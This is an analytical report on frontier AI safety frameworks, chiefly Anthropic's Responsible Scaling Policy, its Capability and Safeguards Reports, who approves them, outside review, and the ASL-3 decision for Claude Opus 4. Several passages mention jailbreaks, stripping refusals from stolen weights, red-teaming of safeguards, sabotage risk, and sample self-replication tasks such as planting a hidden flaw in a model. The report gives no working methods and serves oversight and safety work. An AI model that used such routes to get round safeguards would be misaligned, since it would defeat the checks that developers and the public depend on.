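# Capability reports and safeguards reports in AI developers' safety frameworks

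## What the reports are and what came before them

A capability report sets out the evidence on whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A safeguards report describes the protections around that model and the evidence that they are good enough. The developer's staff write both reports, and its leaders rely on them when deciding whether to release the model. The names come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024). OpenAI adopted its own versions in April 2025. Google DeepMind has a governance body review a written argument for safety.

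The reports support a developer's safety framework, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a plan for assessing and reducing the risks of the developer's AI systems that applies to every advanced model it builds. Frameworks were voluntary at first. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

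### If-then commitments

A safety framework consists largely of conditional promises. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay release, or even development, until they are.

In the Carnegie primer's example, the trigger is a model that can advise a would-be attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant training. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where determined users reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run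 the model and train its refusals away. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not deploy the model or even keep a copy.

The rule has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, a required protection and a decision. The test is the most difficult part. Ideally, one group of amateurs would try to build the weapon with the model's help and another would try without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly give the model easier tasks, such as biology exam questions. A model that does badly on these probably can't help amateurs build the weapon, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can, because a model can pass an exam and still give poor advice in the laboratory.

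Low scores also have a weakness. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may fail a test and then show the ability in a slightly different setting or after further improvements. As models improve, then, the decision depends less on the score itself and more on how someone interprets it. A written report records that interpretation and the company's determination, which is its formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold.

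### Dangerous ability and working protections

Suppose a developer has a model that knows a lot of chemistry. It tests a copy that never refuses a request, and the copy solves 70 out of 100 laboratory problems that beginners usually can't solve. That is above the threshold of 50 that the company had set. The company then gives the finished product, with refusals and filters switched on, to twenty skilled testers, who get one usable answer in a month of trying.

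The score of 70 is evidence about the model's ability, and the single answer is evidence about its safeguards. If a thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards, only the score is still relevant. The single answer is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it may reflect good filters or unimaginative testers.

Anthropic (2023) made this distinction in the first version of its policy. Its capability threshold concerned the model's underlying knowledge, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly undo its safety training for less than 1% of the original training cost. Its test of the safeguards was red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack the product to see whether the model could cause harm under realistic conditions with its protections on. Anthropic also warned that safety training can spoil a capability test, since a model may refuse a question that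 it could have answered. In today's frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually test capabilities before adding protections and analyze the remaining risk afterwards.

### The first three frameworks

The outline came from METR, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state which dangerous abilities they could not yet handle, what protections they relied on, how they would catch early warnings, whether they would pause, and how others could check. METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because it would stop work only if dangerous abilities appeared. It did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. METR had helped Anthropic write its policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling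 AI Safely* notes that OpenAI's framework, which followed three months later, had a similar structure with new terms.

The three early frameworks differed in their details, but all timed their tests partly by "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
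|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Misuse (biological weapons first), self-replication | Cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research |
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including after any rise of more than twofold | Every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning (a target) |
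| If protections are not ready | Pause training | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | Hold release or development, or add other measures |
| Written record | Quarterly report on how the company is carrying out the policy | Monthly report on risks | Response plan once a model triggers a warning |

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second level. A model would reach the third, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

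Anthropic wrote the test for self-replication into the policy. It listed five sample tasks, including planting a hidden flaw in an open-source language model and building a worm that spreads across undefended computers. An expert should need two to eight hours for each. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

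A rule like that leaves little room for dispute, because anyone can count the passes. But Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders. For biological weapons, it had not yet published a test, only a verbal description of the danger and a plan to develop measurements with outside experts, so even the most mechanical of the early frameworks left one of its main risks to judgement.

Anthropic promised that if a model met the threshold before the protections for the next level were ready, the company would pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. Test results went to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the board. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was responsible for making sure the company carried out the policy.

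A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four lapses, which its page of policy updates still lists (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the placeholder tasks without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the promised safety margin. By Anthropic's own assessment, the risk was minimal in every case. In the first two cases, it believed that departing from the letter of the policy had produced a better test. That is a fair argument both for giving staff more discretion and for requiring them to explain in writing how they used it.

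OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, used a scorecard that graded each category of danger low, medium, high or critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a "medium" model gave meaningful help to existing experts, and a "high" one could enable someone with basic training in a relevant field to create a known threat. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on the model with and without its protections. The grade with protections determined whether the model could be released, so a model graded "high" without them could be released if they brought it down to "medium". The scorecard counted protections only as a reduction in the danger grade, and the framework did not require a separate report on whether they would keep working.

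OpenAI was more explicit than the others about who made decisions. Its testing team reported to the leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group's chair passed recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who made the decision, which the board could reverse. The leadership could also decide without the group.

Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, announcing its policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). It called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, one of which was the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The *Frontier Safety Framework* set out tiers of security measures and tiers of release protections, but did not match them to the thresholds. The company would work out the right response after a model had triggered a warning, and it named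 no person or committee to approve that response. Google DeepMind presented the framework as a trial version and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025.

Other developers followed with frameworks, but their commitments differ. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include protections for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. METR's list of nine common elements does not include a written argument that a particular model is safe enough to release.

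### Where the written argument comes from

A safety case is a written, step-by-step argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use, with evidence for each step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues attribute its spread to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following set design rules, and critics objected that this gave them no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases were later adopted in aerospace, defence and self-driving cars.

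A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch how this might look for an AI model. The developer first states an objective, for example that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is less than one in ten million. It then argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event and supports each step with test results. It also states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the model. The developer must also explain why a model below its framework's thresholds is acceptably safe, so showing that it followed the framework is not enough.

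Bengio and colleagues had asked for the same shift in the burden of proof. They wrote that current tests easily miss problems and that governments may not build the expertise to find those problems quickly, so the companies that know the systems best should have to make the case for their safety. The early frameworks already included limited versions of this idea. At one level of its framework, Google DeepMind would use a safety case to set a target for its safeguards and release the model only after showing that they met it. Anthropic's tentative sketch of its fourth safety level called for an "affirmative case" that a model would not undermine the company's safety measures on its own initiative.

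Safety engineers have doubts about how AI developers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. In aviation, engineers develop the safety argument alongside the design, and an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years. Test flights are only one part of the evidence. The AI version tends to begin when the model is finished and to rely on testers having found nothing wrong. The danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the industries that use them, although most practitioners believe they do. The risk of paper safety and the lack of evidence also apply to the reports developers write on their own models.

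### Internal report, summary and system card

Outsiders rarely see the full internal report that a company's leaders use to make their decisions. It can contain details about weapons or security that no company would publish. A summary is a shortened or redacted version for outside readers. A system card, also called a model card, is the public description of a model's testing and safeguards at release. Anthropic was already promising model cards in 2023, before it had any Capability Reports, so a system card does not have to summarise an internal report.

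On its page of updates, Anthropic distinguishes between internal and public reports. When the company admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, it added that its "internal Capability Report" disclosed the limitation. In February 2026 it published what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who have only the public text cannot tell how much the company left out or whether the omissions would change the conclusion. If a system card doesn't mention a weakness, that is poor evidence that the internal report doesn't mention it either.

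To judge whether a model's report was a real check or only paperwork, readers need to know who wrote and approved it, what it had to document, and how much of it the company published. They also need to know what the company changed because of it, such as delaying the release, restricting who could use the model, or adding a protection it had not planned.

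## Anthropic's October 2024 policy: what the two reports had to contain and who approved them

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced its first Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0. The new version dropped the old test for self-replication, which a model passed by completing half of the sample tasks. Staff now had to argue in writing that a model was safely below each threshold, and two executives decided whether the argument was good enough. Anthropic amended the policy on 31 March 2025 (version 2.1) and 14 May 2025 (version 2.2), but the procedure for the two reports stayed nearly the same. It rewrote the policy in February 2026.

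The new policy also redefined the AI Safety Levels, which had classified both models and protections, to classify only protections. At the time, all of Anthropic's models came under the ASL-2 Standard, which included model cards, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and security that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 Standard has a deployment part, which protects against misuse, and a security part, which protects against theft of the model's weights. A threshold can require one part without the other.

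### What triggers an assessment

Anthropic (2024) set two capability thresholds in version 2.0 of its policy. A model would reach the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it. Anthropic would measure this help by comparing what such people could do with full access to the model and what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Fixing the baseline at 2023 keeps it from rising as other companies release stronger models.

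The second threshold concerned AI research. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic defined that speed-up as two years of growth in effective compute, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, occurring in one year. It estimated the average rate at about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold growth from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements made after training. Two years of growth in one would therefore be 35 times 35, or very roughly a thousandfold.

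In version 2.1, Anthropic kept the original weapons threshold as CBRN-3, added a higher one, and divided the AI research threshold in two.

| Threshold | Ability | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 expected, details to follow |
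| AI R&D-4 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing unintended goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

None of these versions set a threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic listed as a danger to investigate. It promised to document notable findings alongside its Capability Reports.

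Staff first make a quick comparison with the last model that went through full testing, and not every model goes on to get a report. They must run a comprehensive assessment if the new model shows a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in the relevant subjects, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order one at any time. Otherwise no further testing is necessary. Because the comparison is always with the last fully tested model, two successive doublings of effective compute trigger an assessment just as one fourfold rise does.

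The trigger is less exact than it looks. Anthropic described how to measure effective compute as an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another measure. It counted other improvements in calendar months because it could not measure how much a model's abilities gain from better prompting or tools. It hoped to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger.

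### The argument in a Capability Report

Anthropic defines a Capability Report as a document attesting that a model is sufficiently far from each relevant threshold. The staff who write it must make a four-part argument that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in the techniques a moderately resourced group could use to improve it. The policy accounts for such improvements because a customer might fine-tune the model through Anthropic's own service, or a thief might steal it in the months after testing.

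The staff begin with threat models. Each combines an attacker, a route to the harm, the steps at which a model's abilities would limit the attacker, and the kind of damage. The staff must make a convincing case that they have covered the most likely and most serious threat models. They must also argue that no untested threat model carries substantial risk, which is much harder because it includes dangers they may not have thought of.

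Next, the evaluations must provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Staff must explain the results and check that a low score reflects the model's ability and not a badly designed test. They should also include results from outside testers where these exist. A critic commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's announcement as posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that nobody can yet explain why models produce the results they do on most such tests. If the critic is right, staff can meet the requirement to explain results only in a weak sense, for instance by showing that the model failed at a particular laboratory step and that the question was fair.

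The third part is elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a model. Staff must assume that attackers may steal the model or use a "jailbreak" to get past its refusals, so they test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. They must also allow for what a realistic attacker could add, such as software tools, fine-tuning or expert prompting. At a minimum, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

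The last part is a forecast of whether more training or better elicitation will raise the scores before the next full round of tests. Anthropic asked only for informal estimates. Its first policy had promised a sixfold safety margin in effective compute between the level at which a test triggered a warning and the level at which a model would be dangerous. The margin was wider than the fourfold interval between tests, so a model should not have been able to become dangerous between one round and the next. Anthropic dropped the margin in version 2.0 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

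If staff cannot make this four-part case, Anthropic must act as though the model has crossed the threshold, apply the ASL-3 protections, and run a second assessment to check that the model does not need even stronger ones. For example, if a model does well on biology exams but nobody knows whether it would be useful in a laboratory, that uncertainty is enough to require the ASL-3 protections, even without proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period in which it could not rule out the danger even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. It first applied the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

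This is the strongest feature of the policy, because it puts the company at a disadvantage when its own tests are weak. But its effect depends on how much doubt the decision-makers will tolerate. In February 2026, with version 2.2 still in force, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted in the same announcement that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone. A stricter reader of the rule might have said that Anthropic had not shown that the model was below the threshold.

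If a model is just below a threshold, the policy also lets the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 protections are ready.

### The argument in a Safeguards Report

When a model needs the ASL-3 Standard, staff write a Safeguards Report for each set of protections that the threshold requires. Anthropic defines it as a document attesting that the protections meet the standard and describing their design, planned implementation and the evidence that they should work. Much of the argument is therefore a prediction about protections that have not yet been tested in public use.

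On the deployment side, staff must show that the protections will hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. There are seven criteria:

- **Threat modelling.** Staff map the ways in which someone could use the released system to cause a catastrophe.
- **Defence in depth.** Several layers of protection each catch attempts that slip past the others.
- **Red-teaming.** Testers show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from the system consistently.
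- **Rapid remediation.** The company can find and fix a jailbreak before it makes much difference to an attacker.
- **Monitoring.** Staff state in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted level of risk, and set up regular checks.
- **Trusted users.** If some customers get a version with fewer protections, vetting and other controls must give equivalent assurance.
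- **Outside hosting.** The criteria still apply when a partner runs the model on its own systems.

The red-teaming criterion leaves the most room for judgement. The test is whether attackers can consistently get help that goes well beyond what other tools already offer, so a single success does not show that the protections fail. Anthropic set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark. It reasoned that the right pass mark depends on the other layers of protection, since a company that spots and fixes jailbreaks quickly can tolerate more of them. That is sensible engineering, but it means nobody outside the company can say beforehand what result would fail. Anthropic acknowledged that the protections might never pass if it published the model's weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation.

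The policy lists potential thieves, and ASL-3 security must protect against most of them, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It need not protect against states that target Anthropic specifically, or against roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Just before the standard was first used, version 2.2 also excluded some company insiders.

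To meet the security criteria, staff must model the threats, follow established security frameworks, plan audits and cover any outside hosting. The frameworks should include strict control over access to the weights, checks on the software used to build models, monitoring, and traps for intruders. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or related work, which is the only numerical target among the criteria. The audit criterion requires only that the company develop plans, so a Safeguards Report could in principle pass before any audit had happened. Those plans should include independent checks and test attacks by recognised outside experts.

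Besides producing a successful Safeguards Report, Anthropic must show that the model is far from the next set of thresholds, for which ASL-3 would be too weak. Those thresholds did not yet exist in version 2.0, and Anthropic promised to write them before deploying a model that needed ASL-3. From version 2.1, it promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its protections.

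If the required protections were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to put in place. For example, Anthropic might block some kinds of answer, switch to a weaker model for a dangerous subject, or move the weights to an isolated network. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that changed least for customers. If no interim measure was adequate, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security, but it expected such steps to be rare. It would also not train an equally capable or stronger model until ASL-3 security was in place, though further training did not require ASL-3 deployment protections.

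A second commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that interim measures have no time limit, so if the full standard turned out to be unachievable, the company could keep a model on the market under them more or less indefinitely. The first policy had called for a detailed post-mortem and a change of policy in a related emergency, when a released model was found to be more capable than its tests had indicated. The commenter thought the new text was slightly worse in that respect.

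### Who approved the reports

The policy sets the same procedure for both reports. It states that Anthropic "will compile" each report but does not name a team or an author. Each report includes a recommendation about deployment and goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision and settle any questions about the release. The policy has no provision for a disagreement between them.

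Internal teams and outside experts comment on the reports, generally to improve future methods. For high-stakes issues, the two executives "will likely" ask for comments before they decide. If they choose to go ahead, they must first send their decision, the report and all the feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two executives must approve ASL-3 protections again at least once a year.

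The board and the Trust therefore learn of a decision after the executives have made it but before Anthropic acts on it. The policy gives neither body a veto and sets no waiting period in which they could object. A board that disagreed would have to rely on its general authority over management. OpenAI's December 2023 framework, by contrast, explicitly allowed its board to reverse the leadership's decision. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite required approval from both the board and the Trust, but only where an argument about the risks already posed by other companies' models played a major role in the decision to proceed.

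The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves training and deployment decisions, checks major contracts, and makes sure the policy has enough staff and money. When the policy's wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of the officer or the chief executive. The officer also receives anonymous reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy, and must promptly tell the board about any breach that poses a material risk.

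The officer both approved releases and heard complaints about them, which was an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic dealt with part of the problem by promising to protect complainants from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer's conduct to board members. But the role stayed with insiders when Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took it over in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was the chief technology officer.

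The board has a firmer role in changing the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. A footnote to this clause describes one change Anthropic might want. If another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections, and this poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards on the grounds that its models would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

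The rationale for the footnote is that one company's restraint achieves little if a reckless competitor releases the same ability anyway. But Anthropic itself would judge how reckless the competitor was and how little its own model added, when it had strong commercial reasons to find in its own favour. A Safeguards Report could then correctly conclude that the protections met a standard the company had just relaxed.

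### Who could read them

Different readers get different versions.

| Reader | What Anthropic promised | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report | Before they decide |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The decision, the report and the feedback | After the decision, before the company goes ahead |
| Some staff | A minimally redacted report | No time stated |
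| Staff with regular clearance | A summary without highly sensitive information | No time stated |
| The public | A summary without sensitive details | When Anthropic deploys the model |
| A US government body | Notice that a model needs more than the ASL-2 Standard | No time stated |

Sharing the reports widely among staff has some value as a check. Many staff can judge the technical work, and Anthropic promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But staff may not read the report until after the release.

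The promise to the public does not cover every model. According to another footnote, if Anthropic keeps training a model or offers it to a limited group instead of deploying it publicly, the company expects to share details of the evaluations with a US government body, but does not commit to doing so. The public would get no summary. This exception was minor in 2024, but it matters more when a company withholds its strongest models.

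### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the new approach as more flexible and inspired by safety cases. The policy's changelog gives more specific reasons. Tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. The most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. Testing every three months had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving them. Anthropic also expected that putting all the evidence in one document would give decision-makers a fuller picture and attract better feedback.

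Anthropic's first year under the old policy gave some support to this reasoning. Of the four lapses it found, only one led to stricter practice. Its tests had lacked some elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and it began to track such gaps systematically. In the other three cases, it relaxed or dropped the requirement. After a late round of tests, it lengthened the interval to six months. The new policy no longer prescribed the self-replication tasks that staff had replaced, and it no longer required the sixfold safety margin, though Anthropic acknowledged that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

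In three of the four cases, the remedy was to loosen the rule. That may have been right each time, since a three-day delay that produces a better test is a minor breach, and a margin that nobody knows how to measure offers little safety. But a company that relaxes the rules it has broken will have fewer breaches in future whether or not it becomes more careful.

The missing elicitation techniques are also the best evidence that written reports are useful, because Anthropic says its internal Capability Report recorded the flaw, which a score alone would not have shown. The company judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. Outsiders could not check this judgement because they had only a sentence about the report.

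The critic on LessWrong thought the new policy was worse because it based safety measures on the personal judgement of Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, rather than on test results, as the old policy was supposed to do. The critic said the two had a huge incentive to release models because holding them back might endanger the company. The second commenter replied that the critic had misread both documents. According to this commenter, the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and the new one required staff to make the case that a model was below the threshold before the executives could accept or reject that case.

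The critic withdrew those two points and apologised, but kept the main objection. An outsider can understand "at least 50% of the tasks" and, given the results, check whether the condition was met, but can't do the same for "sufficiently far" from a threshold. The critic suspected that Anthropic had always estimated the risk by eye and was disappointed to see the practice written into policy.

The reply is right about the order of events but understates the executives' role. Staff who work for the chief executive write the report, and the chief executive and the officer make the final determination. The policy does not protect an author who concludes that the case cannot be made. The critic's remaining objection, however, applies mainly to self-replication. The first policy had no published test for biological weapons, so none was lost, and the new duty to make a written case was a real gain.

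Anthropic could have kept more of the old clarity without going back to rigid tests by publishing, before each round of testing, the results that would indicate a model was no longer safe under the ASL-2 Standard. Outsiders could then have compared the company's decision with its earlier view of what counted as dangerous. Anthropic did promise to describe such results in its public updates, but only "where possible", which left the choice to the company.

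### The promised outside review

A policy that relies so heavily on the company's own judgement needs an outsider to check that the company at least followed the steps. One reader had already suggested an external audit in the comments on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, an earlier post about the company's experience with its first policy. The auditor would review the procedure for reporting breaches and publish an opinion on it.

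In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review roughly once a year of whether it had kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. It repeated the promise in versions 2.1 and 2.2, and the promise was still in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. In mid-November 2026, more than two years after the first promise, the company's page of policy updates listed minor amendments, Risk Reports and a revised procedure for reporting breaches, but no such review. A review may have taken place without appearing there, because Anthropic did not promise to publish it.

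*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review could be done. The reviewer would check only whether the company did what it had promised. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its protections are good enough to control the risk. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, were the only developers the paper named as having committed to a compliance review.

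A reviewer could easily check when a model passed the fourfold mark and when testing ended, whether both executives approved the report, whether the board and the Trust received it before the release, and whether staff got their summaries. It would be much harder to check whether the threat models made a "compelling case". Homewood and colleagues warn that vague commitments can turn a review into a box-ticking exercise, because almost any behaviour satisfies them. One of their examples is the statement in Anthropic's policy that the company "may" consult outside experts before a final decision. They suggest naming the conditions under which the company must consult them.

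Choosing a reviewer involves a trade-off. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Specialist testers such as METR know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combining the two for the more ambitious versions. They also advise against a reviewer that sells the company other services, since wanting to keep the client would give it a reason to be lenient.

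In the least demanding version in the paper, an accounting firm would read documents about how the company is organised, and the company would then announce only that a review had happened. In the most demanding version, reviewers would come every year, interview staff and examine internal reports and technical systems. The company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. Anthropic promised a yearly review focused on procedure but did not specify the other details.

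A review also has drawbacks, because it takes up managers' time and gives more people access to sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues mention an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to break into data belonging to the bank Capital One. Employees may also hold back what they know for fear of retaliation. However, Homewood and colleagues also cite research from other industries in which people worked more carefully when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from their own managers. That evidence comes from ordinary companies, so it supports the case for a review only indirectly, but the problems it describes are the ones that Anthropic's internal reporting channel was meant to catch.

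Outside review of the substance came before any outside review of procedure. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers part of the February 2026 report that succeeded the older documents. METR's reviewers had access to non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. A procedural review would not have addressed that question, because Anthropic could have compiled the document, approved it and sent it to the board and the Trust as promised without making the argument any stronger.

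## Claude Opus 4 (May 2025): the first model released under stronger safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the ASL-3 Standard, which it had never applied before. On the same day it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 Standard. Three public documents explain the decision: a system card for both models, a report on activating the new protections, and a redacted version of the Safeguards Report on misuse.

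### What "below the threshold" had meant

Two earlier models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed under ASL-2 despite doing well on some tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models, each had beaten human experts on 18 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the warning line of 27. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also outscored the average expert on a set of virology questions with images. In a test of planning a biological attack, people who used it scored 1.53 times as high as people who had only the internet.

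Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company expected future models to be near or over the threshold soon. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model, whether or not tests had shown that the model needed them.

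Outsiders questioned how hard Anthropic had tried to bring out the older models' abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, disputed the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had got less out of the model than it could have on at least one test. AI Lab Watch's later post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that, on a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and 0.24 from its successor, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic had warned, without explaining why, that the scores were not directly comparable.

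### Why Anthropic could not rule out the threshold

The Frontier Red Team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, wrote the Capability Report for Opus 4. Another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised it. The report covers several versions of the model saved during training, including some without safety training. It includes all their scores because different versions were strongest in different subjects.

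Anthropic ran its own weapons tests only for biology. It relied on the British and American government AI institutes for analysis of chemical weapons, and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons. That agency gave Anthropic only high-level results.

A planning trial came closest to testing the threshold itself. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through outside contractors, had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

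The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated the "uplift", the ratio of a group's score to the control group's, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to it to rule out the danger.

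That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control and Opus 4 scores. If the true scores were at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. But every participant made critical errors, and a written plan is a much weaker test than laboratory work.

The other tests for the threshold gave mixed results.

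| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge | As good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
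| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that also evades screening | Not met | Not met |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Met on three | Close on three |

In the two long virology tasks, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to complete a series of design and laboratory-planning steps. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one of the two tasks. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

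Anthropic described the stronger protections as a precaution and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. But its policy required ASL-3 once staff could not show that the model was safely below the threshold. OpenAI made a similar precautionary finding about one of its products that July.

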